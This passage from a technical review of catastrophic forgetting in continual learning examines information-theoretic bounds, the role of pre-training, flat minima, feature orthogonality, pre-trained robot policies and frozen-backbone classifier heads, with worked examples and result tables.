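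Repeated passes over the task sequence greatly reduce the memory needed. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b bits, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an allowed error of 1%, the lower limit for one pass is about 10,000 × d × b bits. The algorithm needs around 100 × d × b with four passes and around 10 × d × b with eight. Chen and colleagues see this as encouraging for replay, but the comparison is loose because their algorithm returns to each task for fresh examples, whereas a replay buffer holds a few old ones and itself takes up memory.

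The lower bound on memory holds even for a learner designed specifically for the family of rules, so pre-training could reduce the memory needed only by narrowing down which rules in the family are plausible. It may well do so for real images, since the theorem concerns a worst case constructed in its proof. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee that pre-training reduces the memory needed, but it does not show that any particular pre-trained model will forget.

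### Context channel capacity

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, makes a stronger claim, that a network's architecture determines whether it forgets. A context signal is any input that carries information about the current task, such as a task label or the average brightness of a batch of images. Some architectures use this signal, c, to generate the weights θ(c) that make the prediction. The context channel capacity is the largest possible mutual information between the two:

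C_ctx = max I(c; θ(c)),

where the maximum is over all distributions of the context signal. A network that uses the same weights for every input has a capacity of zero.

The first of the framework's two arguments concerns learners that keep only one set of weights and update it using the current task's data. If the tasks are independent, the information that the weights hold about task 1 cannot increase after task 1 ends. Cheng presents this as proof that forgetting is inevitable, but the information could also stay constant. Forgetting is unavoidable only when the tasks together need more bits than the weights can hold. If the weights can hold C bits and every task needs at least R bits, the learner can retain at most C/R tasks.

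Cheng's experiments are far from that limit. The main test network has about 235,000 weights, or 7.5 million bits at 32 bits each. With five pairs of handwritten digits, the limit would apply only if each pair needed more than 1.5 million bits. Cheng nevertheless attributes the 18.9% final accuracy of elastic weight consolidation to exhausted capacity. The same network reached 85.9% with replay, so it had room for much more than it retained with elastic weight consolidation.

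Cheng's second argument gives a lower limit on average forgetting:

forgetting ≥ (1 − C_ctx / H(T)) × maximal forgetting,

or zero if the bracket is negative. H(T) is the entropy of the task, which is 2.32 bits for five tasks. A network with zero capacity should therefore forget as much as possible, whatever its training method. The experiments contradict this:

| Method | Measured context capacity | Forgetting (percentage points) |
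|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0 | 97.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 97.6 |
| LwF | 0 | 54.8 |
| Replay | 0 | 12.5 |
| CFlow | 0 | 6.1 |
| Hypernetwork given the task | 0.976 | 0.0 |

Cheng measures a proxy for capacity by giving the model the wrong task's context and recording how far accuracy falls. LwF, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, is the clearest counterexample because it stores no old data.

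The proof has two errors. It uses a weaker form of Fano's inequality that subtracts 1 from the remaining uncertainty, but leaves out this subtraction, so its lower bound on forgetting is too high. For five tasks and zero capacity, the calculation supports 66% of maximal forgetting, not 100%. The more serious error is assuming that weights that don't reveal the task must fail on it. One set of weights can work for all five tasks, as it does when a network trains on them together.

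The hypernetwork's perfect score is also weak evidence. Cheng trained the hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, on all the tasks jointly rather than in sequence, so it had no opportunity to forget.

The first argument still applies to pre-trained weights, because later training overwrites them. But pre-training could reduce R, the amount of information that each task must add. If R fell from 100,000 bits to 10,000, the limit for Cheng's network would rise from 75 tasks to 750. If a pre-trained model performs better than chance on a task before training on it, it needs no new bits to remain above chance. However, any general knowledge that the weights must also retain uses some of their capacity.

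The second argument does not set a valid limit. The closest case in Cheng's experiments is CFlow, which was designed to adapt its weights to the context but did not use the context and relied on starting weights learned in advance. Replacing those with random weights reduced its accuracy from 92.4% to 52.4%. A network with good starting weights can evidently forget little even without a usable context channel. However, CFlow had learned its starting weights from the same five tasks, so this result does not show that general pre-training would have the same effect.

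### Limiting forgetting through prompt drift

An upper limit on forgetting is more useful to a system designer, provided it can be calculated. In *Information-Theoretic Decoupled Prompt Tuning for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive one for CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with text. They freeze CLIP and train prompts for its text input. For each image, the system draws a shared prompt from a Gaussian distribution that can drift as later tasks arrive.

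Their theorem limits the average rise in expected loss on earlier tasks:

average forgetting ≤ (L/T) × Σ_{t<T} √(½ KL_t).

T is now the number of tasks, and L limits how fast the loss can change. KL_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompt distribution just after task t and the one after the last task, averaged over task t's images. It measures how much the two distributions differ.

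The divergence has a simple formula for Gaussians, but calculating the average requires images from the old tasks, which the method does not store. The limit can also be very loose. Suppose L is 1 and the prompt's mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of its 1,024 coordinates, with no change in spread. The divergence is then 5.12 nats, and that task's term is √2.56 = 1.6, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

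Zhang and colleagues tested the method but did not compare the calculated limit with measured forgetting. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, removing the losses that discourage drift raised the forgetting measure from 6.70 to 8.41 points. The theorem predicts an increase, but they removed a loss on CLIP's text features at the same time.

Another of their results shows that the theorem does not cover everything the forgetting measure includes in class-incremental learning. CLIP without any further training had a forgetting measure of 8.67 points on the same test, even though its weights never changed and so had no drift. Its accuracy on early classes presumably fell because each new task added more classes to choose from. The theorem excludes this effect by assuming that each old task keeps a fixed decoder, the part that turns a prompt into class probabilities.

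### Mutual-information bounds for replay

The bounds for replay apply instead to the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples. A model that has forgotten everything can still have no gap if its loss is equally high on both.

In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) first bound the gap between training loss and average loss over all tasks using the mutual information between the trained weights and the data, including the replay buffer. This is impractical to calculate for a large network. They also wrongly treat the loss on the training mixture as an unbiased estimate of the loss over all tasks. Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples of a new task and 100 of an old one. A fixed rule that is always right on the new task and always wrong on the old one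 has a training loss of 0.09, but its average loss over the two tasks is 0.5. Because the rule contains no information about the data, the theorem implies a gap of zero, but the actual gap is 0.41. The usual argument supports a bound for new examples drawn in the same proportions as the training mixture.

Their later bounds are easier to calculate. Each training example is paired with an unused one, and the bounds depend on how much the difference between the two losses reveals about which one the model trained on. If the model makes no errors on the training examples and is wrong on 10% of the unused ones, the difference reveals 0.1 bits per pair on average. The simplest bound then allows a gap of up to 37% between training and test error, while a sharper result for this special case gives exactly 10%.

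Wen and colleagues compared several of these bounds with measured gaps, using a small network on MNIST and a pre-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). Both the bounds and the gaps shrank as the amount of training data grew. The bounds can therefore be calculated for a pre-trained model, but the experiments don't show that pre-training reduces the gap, because they didn't include the same ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

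Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, give every task equal weight, which avoids the problem with the mixture. They divide the limit on the gap into two parts. One reflects how far the features of the stored examples have drifted from those of the old task as a whole, because the network adapts to the examples it replays. The other reflects how strongly the later layers depend on the training data, and it shrinks as the effective sample size grows:

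N = 1 / ((T − 1)/m + 1/n),

where m is the number of stored examples per old task and n the number for the current one. With eight tasks and 40 stored examples each, raising n from 500 to 5,000 only increases N from 5.65 to 5.71. Doubling the buffer almost doubles it. Gong and colleagues explicitly warn that this second part is not a measure of forgetting.

They could calculate the terms exactly in a simple simulated problem, but acknowledge that the constants are loose for deep networks. They therefore tested whether the gap scales as buffer size to the power −0.5, as predicted. The measured exponent was close, at −0.443, but its 95% interval (−0.498 to −0.391) narrowly excludes −0.5. They attribute the difference to other terms that also vary with the buffer.

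Their evidence on forgetting itself comes from the alignment between the gradients of old and new tasks, a diagnostic they derived from the theory. For ordinary replay, the correlation between alignment and forgetting was −0.95 on CIFAR-100 and −0.80 on a harder image set, after they controlled for task order and age. Forgetting tended to be lower when the gradients were better aligned, as the first-order formula for gradient descent would suggest. The relationship did not hold for iCaRL (+0.08 and +0.13), a replay method that classifies images by their distance from the average features of stored examples.

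## The view that pre-trained weights resist forgetting

These theoretical results all allow for a pre-trained network that forgets very little, and some experiments have found networks close to this. The most optimistic view is that pre-training gives the weights values at which later training causes little forgetting. If so, a developer could fine-tune a model on one task after another without replay, weight penalties or separate parameters, and the model would lose almost none of its performance on earlier tasks.

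### Small networks in 1993

Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington made an early case for this view in 1993. They pre-trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain, one whose items follow regular patterns, before sequential learning began. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, interference then disappeared from later learning. In McCloskey and Cohen's earlier network, which had no pre-training, accuracy on the first set of sums fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials on the second set, and to zero within fifteen.

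Hetherington measured forgetting by "savings", an idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory. The experimenter trains the network on new items and then measures how long it takes to relearn the old ones. A network that gets every old item wrong may still have kept something that lets it relearn them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* reports that pre-training could almost eliminate interference by this measure. But savings are a more lenient test than accuracy, and they are evidence of memory only if the network took longer to learn the items the first time, because a pre-trained network may learn everything in its domain quickly.

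There were two explanations for the result. One is that the network learns the regularities of the domain from a random sample, so new items resemble those it has already learned and the weights barely need to change. The other is that a pre-trained network encodes new items with less overlap, so a change made for one item does less harm to the others. Both explanations have reappeared in work on large models. However, the pre-training items in the 1993 study were of the same kind as the later ones, so the result doesn't show that general pre-training would help with an unrelated task.

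### The forgetting frontier

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on modern image classifiers. They pre-trained most of their models on ImageNet21k, which has about 14 million labelled images in some 26,000 categories. They then fine-tuned each model on two tasks from CIFAR-10, first classifying aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then classifying dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own head, so this was task-incremental learning.

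Since a model can avoid forgetting by barely learning the new task, Ramasesh and colleagues trained each model at several learning rates and recorded its accuracy on both the old task and the new one throughout training on the new one. For each level of accuracy on the old task, they found the model's highest accuracy on the new one. They call the resulting curve the forgetting frontier. A model whose frontier lies above another's can learn the new task equally well while retaining more accuracy on the old one.

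The results strongly favoured pre-training. A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% on the first task, and one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study of the same kind of sequence, a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, lost close to 40% without protection against forgetting, 20% with elastic weight consolidation and 5% with replay. When the larger transformer learned CIFAR-100 as a sequence of ten tasks of ten classes each, it lost 1.8% per task on average and 2.9% at most.

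ResNets with self-supervised pre-training also resisted forgetting, and preliminary tests on language models gave similar results. In a domain-incremental test, Ramasesh and colleagues used a single head for both tasks. For example, a model might learn "aquatic mammal" from dolphins and "tree" from maples, then train only on whales and willows with the same labels. Larger pre-trained models again forgot little.

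Pre-trained models usually start with higher accuracy. To control for this, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped the first round of fine-tuning early, so that pre-trained ResNets were no more accurate on the first task than ResNets trained from scratch. The pre-trained networks still forgot much less. The comparison left out transformers because one trained from scratch could not exceed 75% accuracy on five classes, while the same model with pre-training passed 98%.

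This is strong evidence that the benefit goes beyond a better starting score, but the comparison matched accuracy, not the amount of training. The networks trained from scratch had 15,000 steps per task, and the pre-trained ones had 500 or fewer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from needing less training on the new task, which leaves less time to damage the old one. A developer benefits either way, but needing less training is different from having weights that resist damage. Reassuringly, forgetting did not increase when Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models on the first task for ten times longer than necessary, but they do not report the same test for the second task.

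The resistance also did not extend to the pre-training task. The largest ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet21k fell from 44.6% to 20.8% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and to 0.3% after fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers. The largest transformer's accuracy fell less, from 47.7% to 43.0% and 30.2% respectively. So a model can forget little of earlier tasks (horizontal forgetting) but much of what it learned in pre-training (vertical forgetting).

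### Pre-trained and random weights on text and images

Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, compared the same architectures with pre-trained and random starting weights. They used ResNet-18 for images, with classes resembling CIFAR-100's removed from its pre-training data, and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text. They kept the other training settings fixed and averaged results over five task sequences per benchmark. All tests were task-incremental.

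The table gives their results for sequential fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting. "Accuracy when learned" is the mean accuracy on each task immediately after training on it. Forgetting is in percentage points.

| Sequence | Forgetting, random weights | Forgetting, pre-trained | Accuracy when learned, random weights | Accuracy when learned, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs of question topics (Split YahooQA) | 26.4 | 9.5 | 94.2% | 95.2% |
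| Five different text datasets | 36.7 | 16.7 | 73.6% | 77.7% |
| Five tasks from CIFAR-100 (Split CIFAR-50) | 23.7 | 7.1 | 66.4% | 93.4% |
| Twenty tasks from CIFAR-100 | 39.1 | 13.8 | 78.0% | 95.8% |
| Five different image datasets | 51.5 | 38.3 | 85.2% | 95.5% |

The question-topic sequence gives the cleanest comparison because each task had about 279,000 training examples, enough for the randomly initialized network to learn almost as well as the pre-trained one. The pre-trained network still forgot about a third as much. On the CIFAR-100 sequences, the pre-trained network started with higher accuracy and still lost less. It also learned every set of tasks better than the random network did, so poor learning can't explain its low forgetting.

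Pre-training alone sometimes reduced forgetting more than replay alone. On the five text datasets, forgetting was 16.7 points for a pre-trained model with no protection and 21.6 points for a randomly initialised model with replay. Combining pre-training with replay lowered it to 9.4 points. On Split CIFAR-50, however, adding replay with one stored image per class did not change the pre-trained network's forgetting, which stayed at 7.1 points.

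Pre-training helped least on the five image datasets in the last row, which contain everyday photographs, house numbers, handwritten digits, items of clothing and letters in different typefaces. It reduced forgetting by only 26% there, compared with 64% to 70% when the tasks came from a single dataset. The pre-trained network's average accuracy fell from 95.5% when it had just learned each task to 57.2% after the whole sequence. Forgetting also increased on a longer and more varied text sequence. RoBERTa-base, a language model pre-trained on more diverse text, forgot 9.5 points over five text datasets and 21.0 over fifteen.

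A good result on split CIFAR is therefore weak evidence about varied tasks. Mehta and colleagues themselves question whether such benchmarks are still suitable for studying forgetting in pre-trained models.

### Flat minima

Mehta and colleagues explain the benefit by the shape of the loss around the weights that the network reaches. Störk's formula for a linear layer extends approximately to a whole network. If later training moves the weights by Δθ from the bottom of task A's loss, that loss rises by about

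ΔL_A ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖².

Here H, which replaces Σ_A, is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. A "flat" minimum is one with low curvature.

For example, suppose the weights move a distance of 0.3. If the top curvature is 10, the loss on A can rise by at most ½ × 10 × 0.3² = 0.45. If the top curvature is 2, the limit is ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 0.09, which is five times smaller.

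Mehta and colleagues looked for this effect by plotting the first task's loss across the region of weight space that training had passed through. The weights of pre-trained networks moved about as far as those of randomly initialized networks, but the first task's loss rose much less along the way. This counts against the idea that pre-trained networks forget less only because their weights move less, at least in these experiments.

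They also measured sharpness at each minimum. They searched a small box around the weights for the highest loss and calculated how far it exceeded the loss at the centre. Sharpness was 2.1 with random weights and 0.1 with pre-trained ones for the five image datasets, and 2.3 and 0.2 for Split CIFAR-50.

These figures fit the hypothesis, but the size of the effect varies in a way it does not predict. On the question-topic sequence, pre-training reduced sharpness only from 10.4 to 8.8 but reduced forgetting by nearly two thirds. On the five image datasets, it reduced sharpness by about 95% but forgetting by only a quarter. The sharpness measure may partly explain this mismatch, since it searches only 100 random dimensions of a space with millions (66 million for DistilBERT). So small a random sample will probably miss both the steepest directions and the direction in which the next task moves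 the weights.

A more direct test is to change the flatness deliberately. Mehta and colleagues pre-trained two networks on house numbers, one with a method designed to reach a flat minimum and the other with a method designed to reach a sharp one. The two were almost equally accurate (92.0% and 92.4%), but their top curvatures were about 340 and 1,420. Ordinary training gave about 1,240, so the "sharp" network was not unusually sharp. They then trained both on five pairs of handwritten digits, along with two networks that had no pre-training. One started from ordinary random weights and the other from MetaInit, which feeds the network noise and rescales its random weights so that the gradient changes little after one step.

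They fine-tuned each network with ordinary gradient descent and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At every step, SAM looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss and then lowers the loss there, which steers training towards flat regions. The results are the average forgetting, in percentage points, over 25 task sequences:

| Starting weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with SAM |
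|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Random, rescaled by MetaInit | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Pre-trained, sharp minimum | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Pre-trained, flat minimum | 4.3 | 2.0 |

The forgetting scores varied widely between sequences, but the pattern is consistent. Making the minimum flatter helped even without pre-training data, which suggests that flatness itself reduces forgetting. Pre-training also seems to help in some other way, because the network with the sharp pre-trained start forgot less than half as much as the randomly initialized one, and its advantage remained when both used SAM.

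Another of their results does not fit the flatness explanation well. When they used SAM on pre-trained networks, forgetting fell from 38.3 to 25.6 points on the five image datasets and from 7.1 to 4.2 on Split CIFAR-50. Yet the measured sharpness did not fall, and it rose slightly with the larger of two search boxes. Either the measure does not capture the relevant kind of flatness, or SAM reduces forgetting in some other way.

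The inequality also gives only an upper limit on how much the old task's loss can rise, and reducing that limit does not guarantee a smaller rise. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, while a flatter minimum has a curvature of 2 in both. If the new task moves the weights by 0.3 in the first minimum's shallow direction, the loss rises by only 0.0045. The same movement at the flatter minimum raises it by 0.09. The distance the weights move matters too. A movement of 0.67 at a curvature of 2 raises the loss about as much as a movement of 0.3 at a curvature of 10. The quadratic approximation also holds only near the minimum, so it may fail after long training on very different tasks, which is when forgetting is worst.

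### Near-orthogonal features

Ramasesh and colleagues looked instead at whether different classes use different features, which was also Hetherington's explanation. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the head. Let f(x) be the list of features that the backbone computes for an image x, and let w_c be the head's weights for class c. The score for that class is the dot product

s_c(x) = w_c · f(x).

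Now take one training step on a new image x′. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for w_c is e_c f(x′), where e_c is the probability that the model gave to class c, minus 1 if c is the right answer. The step therefore adds −η e_c f(x′) to w_c, and the score for an old image x changes by

Δs_c(x) = −η e_c [f(x′) · f(x)].

If the two feature vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), their dot product is zero and the old score does not change at all.

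Suppose a model is learning to recognize dogs and gives a dog picture a 0.6 probability of being a cat. Training lowers the "cat" score for that picture, but it also lowers the "cat" score for an old picture of a cat. With a step size of 1 and feature vectors of length 1, the old picture's score falls by 0.54 if the cosine similarity between the two pictures' feature vectors is 0.9, and by only 0.06 if it is 0.1.

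The protection also holds over any number of training steps. Each step adds a multiple of some new image's features to the head, so the old scores stay the same if all of the new features are orthogonal to the old ones. The exception is a bias, a constant that many heads add to each class's score. Changing it affects every image because it doesn't depend on the features.

To measure how far two classes overlap, Ramasesh and colleagues use the trace overlap:

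S_AB = Tr(Θ_AB Θ_ABᵀ) / √[Tr(Θ_AA Θ_AAᵀ) × Tr(Θ_BB Θ_BBᵀ)].

The matrix Θ_AB contains the dot product of every feature vector from class A with every one from class B. The numerator of S_AB sums the squares of these dot products, and the denominator corrects for the vectors' lengths. An S_AB of zero means every vector in one class is orthogonal to every vector in the other. If the feature vectors within each class all point in one direction, S_AB is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

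After training on the first CIFAR-10 task, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet-101 trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pre-trained one. Overlap also fell as pre-trained models grew, and the transformers had less overlap than the ResNets. Forgetting followed the same pattern, so Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that orthogonality is a "partial explanation" of why pre-trained models resist forgetting.

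It would have to be partial, because 0.466 is far from orthogonal. In the simple case of one direction per class, it corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for the network trained from scratch. An update on a new class would still have 68% of its full effect on the old one, down from 95%. Ramasesh and other colleagues had also found earlier that forgetting is worst at intermediate overlap, because a new task that closely resembles the old one may not need conflicting weights. If so, a fall from 0.907 to 0.466 does not by itself imply less forgetting.

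There is also a gap between the derivation and the main experiment. In the two-task CIFAR-10 test, each task had a separate head, so the second task never changed the first task's head. All of the forgetting had to come from changes in the backbone. The same reasoning does extend to a layer inside the backbone, where a small step changes an old score by approximately

Δs(x) ≈ −η [h(x′) · h(x)] [δ(x′) · δ(x)].

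Here h is the layer's input. The vector δ(x) describes how the old score depends on the layer's output, and δ(x′) describes how the new loss does. If the two inputs or the two δ vectors are orthogonal, changes to that layer do no harm. But Ramasesh and colleagues measured overlap only in the features that enter the head. Overlap may also be low in earlier layers when it is low there, but they would need to measure those layers to show it.

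Flatness and orthogonality are compatible, and both appear in the expression ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ. Flatness makes H smaller, while orthogonal features keep Δθ away from the directions in which H is large. If familiar items need little adjustment, as was suggested in 1993, Δθ itself would also be shorter. Neither paper measured flatness and overlap in the same networks, so we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

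### Pre-trained robot policies

More recent evidence comes from robot control, where models output a series of movements instead of a label. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) tested Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, which both have about three billion parameters and take camera images and a written instruction as input. It compared them with three policies of 15 to 26 million parameters, trained from scratch except for a frozen language encoder.

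They used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and trained models to imitate demonstrations from four sets of ten tasks. In one set, LIBERO-Object, each instruction names a different grocery item, as in "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The instruction specifies the task, so the model does not have to identify it from the images. This makes the test closest to task-incremental learning, although all ten tasks share the same output layers.

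The replay buffer held 1,000, 100 or 10 recorded moments from each earlier task, or about 20%, 2% and 0.2% of the data. Half of each training batch came from the buffer. To measure forgetting, Liu and colleagues took the success rate on each task just after learning it, subtracted the success rate at every later stage, and averaged the differences. A score of 0.70 therefore means a loss of 70 percentage points, and a negative score means that the model improved on old tasks. These are the results on LIBERO-Object:

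| Old data available | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 | Three small policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| About 2% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| About 0.2% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.37 to 0.70 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | Not reported |

With 20% replay, the pre-trained models forgot almost nothing. Averaged over all four sets of tasks, Pi0 improved slightly on old tasks (−0.016) and GR00T lost 0.027, while the small policies lost between 0.127 and 0.245. But the pre-trained models were also larger, so the difference may not be due to pre-training alone.

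When Liu and colleagues trained the Pi0 architecture from scratch with 20% replay, it did not forget. Its forgetting score over three sets of tasks was −0.039, about the same as the fully pre-trained version's −0.032. Pre-training did improve learning. The average success rate was 66% without pre-training, 86% with full pre-training, and 90% with pre-training only on images and text, with no robot data. In further tests without pre-training, the smallest Pi0 variant had a forgetting score of 0.110 and the largest −0.052. Plentiful replay and a large model therefore seem sufficient to prevent forgetting here, while pre-training mainly raised the success rate.

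The evidence for pre-training is stronger at 2% replay. On LIBERO-Object, the small policies forgot at least three times as much as either pre-trained model. Size could again explain part of this, but Liu and colleagues also compared three versions of Pi0. They found that the gap between pre-trained and untrained starting weights widened as the buffer shrank. With only ten stored moments per task, the fully pre-trained version kept part of its ability on some tasks and forgot less than the other two.

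Raw losses become misleading at that buffer size, because if a policy rarely succeeded to begin with, its success rate cannot fall far. On LIBERO-10, the most varied set of tasks, GR00T had an average loss of 0.77 from an average starting success rate of 85%, while one small policy had a loss of 0.34 from a starting rate of 37%. Relative to their starting rates, both lost at least 90% of what they had learned, as did the other three models.

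Without replay, the pre-trained robot models forgot most of what they had learned on LIBERO-Object. Pi0 had a success rate of 91% on tasks it had just learned and then lost 70 points on average, while GR00T started at 96% and lost 75. Elastic weight consolidation reduced Pi0's drop to 61 points but did not help GR00T. By contrast, a pre-trained image classifier lost 1.8% over ten tasks. It had a separate head for each task and trained for 200 steps on each, while the robot models shared their output layers and trained for 10,000. Either difference could have contributed, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

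GR00T's vision and language backbone stayed frozen throughout training. Only the action head, which turns features into movements, was trainable, and it was also pre-trained. Freezing the backbone and pre-training the action head did not prevent forgetting.

In Pi0, by contrast, all components could change. To locate the forgetting, Liu and colleagues saved the model after one task and again after the next, then swapped parts between the two copies. Giving the earlier copy either the later backbone or the later action head reduced its success on the earlier task. The later backbone reduced success more in all four sets of tasks, and most in LIBERO-10, where the scenes differ most. Replacing the action head reduced it only slightly in LIBERO-Object, where the movements are similar and mainly the object changes.

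Pi0's lost skills were easy to restore. Liu and colleagues took its backbone after it had learned a further task and retrained the model on the earlier one. The model regained its previous best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small policy needed 33% in one set of tasks and 136% to 187% in the other three, so it usually took longer to relearn a task than to learn it.

This is the savings test that Hetherington used, with the comparison it needs. Pi0 was already pre-trained and had usually been trained on similar tasks when it first learned each skill, so general fluency probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference in speed. Much of what Pi0 had learned about the task probably survived in the backbone, even though the model could no longer perform it reliably. But recovering the skill required the task's full original dataset, which a developer who trains without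 replay may no longer have.

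## The view that pre-trained features should be left unchanged

If much of an old skill survives in the backbone, as it seems to have done in Pi0, a developer could stop training the backbone. On this view, the main benefit of pre-training is that it provides features good enough to freeze. A frozen backbone produces the same features for an image at the end of the sequence as at the start, so only the head can forget, and some ways of computing the head prevent it from forgetting too.

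With a frozen backbone, accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of head. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) froze a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet21k and tested it on CIFAR-100, split into ten class-incremental tasks. With an ordinary linear head trained by gradient descent, final average accuracy was 17.7%, below the 33.6% they got by training the whole network. When they instead classified each image by comparing its features with the average features of every class, accuracy was 83.7%. Both frozen versions used the same backbone, so the difference came entirely from the head. GR00T's failure fits this pattern, since its backbone was frozen but gradient descent kept changing its action head.

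### Nearest class means

The nearest-class-mean classifier stores one vector per class, the mean of the features f(x) over that class's n_k training images:

μ_k = (1/n_k) Σ f(x).

A new image gets the label of the class whose mean features are closest to its own. Learning a new class adds a mean without changing the others. If more images of a known class arrive later, perhaps from a new domain, a running sum and a count are enough to update its mean exactly. The idea predates the current interest in large models. For example, *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) tested heads of this kind as a way to avoid interference in the last layer.

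Accuracy can still fall as classes are added, because some old images may lie closer to a new class's mean than to their own. In one test in *First Session Adaptation* (Panos, Kobe and colleagues, 2023), a frozen network with a head of this general type scored about 93% on the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 and 68% on all hundred.

A mean also doesn't show how widely a class is spread. Suppose the first of two features varies by about 10 within every class, perhaps because it responds to lighting, while the second varies by only 0.1. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (1, 1). An image with features (5, 0) is closer to B's mean (a distance of 4.1, against 5 for A), even though its second feature matches A's mean and is ten times the usual spread away from B's. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this by scaling distances by the spread, using a covariance matrix shared by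 all classes. LDA can also compute this matrix from running sums.

### Ridge regression from running sums

Ridge regression makes a similar correction and has a simple derivation. Let Φ be a matrix with one row of features per training example, and let Y have a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere. The head's weights W should minimise

‖ΦW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term keeps the weights small. Setting the gradient to zero gives (ΦᵀΦ + λI)W = ΦᵀY, and so

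W = (G + λI)⁻¹C, with G = ΦᵀΦ and C = ΦᵀY.

G and C are sums over examples, so the developer can add each task's contribution, Φ_tᵀΦ_t to G and Φ_tᵀY_t to C, and then delete that task's images. Since the order of a sum doesn't matter, the final W is exactly what training on all the data together would have given for the same λ.

For example, suppose task 1 has one example with features (1, 0) and class A, and task 2 has one with features (1, 1) and class B. With λ = 0, the totals are

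G = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[2, 1], [1, 1]],

C = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 1]] = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],

which give W = G⁻¹C = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]. Multiplying the features by W gives scores of (1, 0) for the first example and (0, 1) for the second, so both are right. Gradient descent on one task at a time does worse. Starting from zero, it reaches [[1, 0], [0, 0]] after task 1 and [[0.5, 0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] after task 2. It then classifies the second example correctly but gives the first a score of 0.5 for each class.

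The sums G and C also let the head distinguish classes from different tasks, even though those classes never appear together in training. They contain everything the joint solution uses to tell the classes apart, so the head needs no separate step to identify the task.

The guarantee covers only a linear head on fixed features. If no linear head suits all the tasks, the running sums will still give the exact joint solution, but that solution will be bad. With 768 features, G has about 590,000 entries however many tasks there are. This doesn't contradict the memory bound of Chen and colleagues, because that bound applies to learners that must achieve a low error on every task, which this method doesn't guarantee.

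### Random projections and numerical stability

A linear head can do more when it has more features. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the 768 features of a frozen vision transformer by a random matrix to produce 10,000 new ones, sets the negative values to zero, and computes a ridge regression head on the result. The random matrix is never trained, so it cannot cause forgetting.

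Setting the negative values to zero is essential. Suppose class A has examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear head can separate them. But if two new features equal x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, with negative values set to zero, their sum is 2 for every example of A and 0 for every example of B. If negative values were kept, the projection followed by the head would still be a linear function of the original features, and McDonnell and colleagues found no improvement in that case, however many projections they used.

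These are their final accuracies in per cent, with ten class-incremental tasks per dataset. The last column gives the accuracy from fine-tuning the whole network on all the data at once.

| Dataset | Class means | Ridge | Ridge with random projection | Joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | 85.1 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
| Cartoons, graffiti and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 61.2 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 86.6 |
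| Photographs chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | 49.3 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 70.8 |
| 196 car models | 37.7 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 86.9 |

On the bird dataset, the frozen features come within two points of joint fine-tuning. On the car dataset, the ridge head accounts for most of the improvement over class means, but the frozen features still trail joint fine-tuning by 21 points.

The random features create a numerical problem, which *LoRanPAC* (Peng, Agterberg and colleagues, 2024) traced to the eigenvalues of the feature matrix. These measure how strongly the data vary in each direction, and they ranged from about 10¹¹ down to 10⁻⁵. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors in the strongest directions can be as large as the entire signal in the weakest. Solving for W divides by the eigenvalues, which magnifies those errors. In the paper's tests without correction,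 accuracy collapsed once the tiny eigenvalues appeared.

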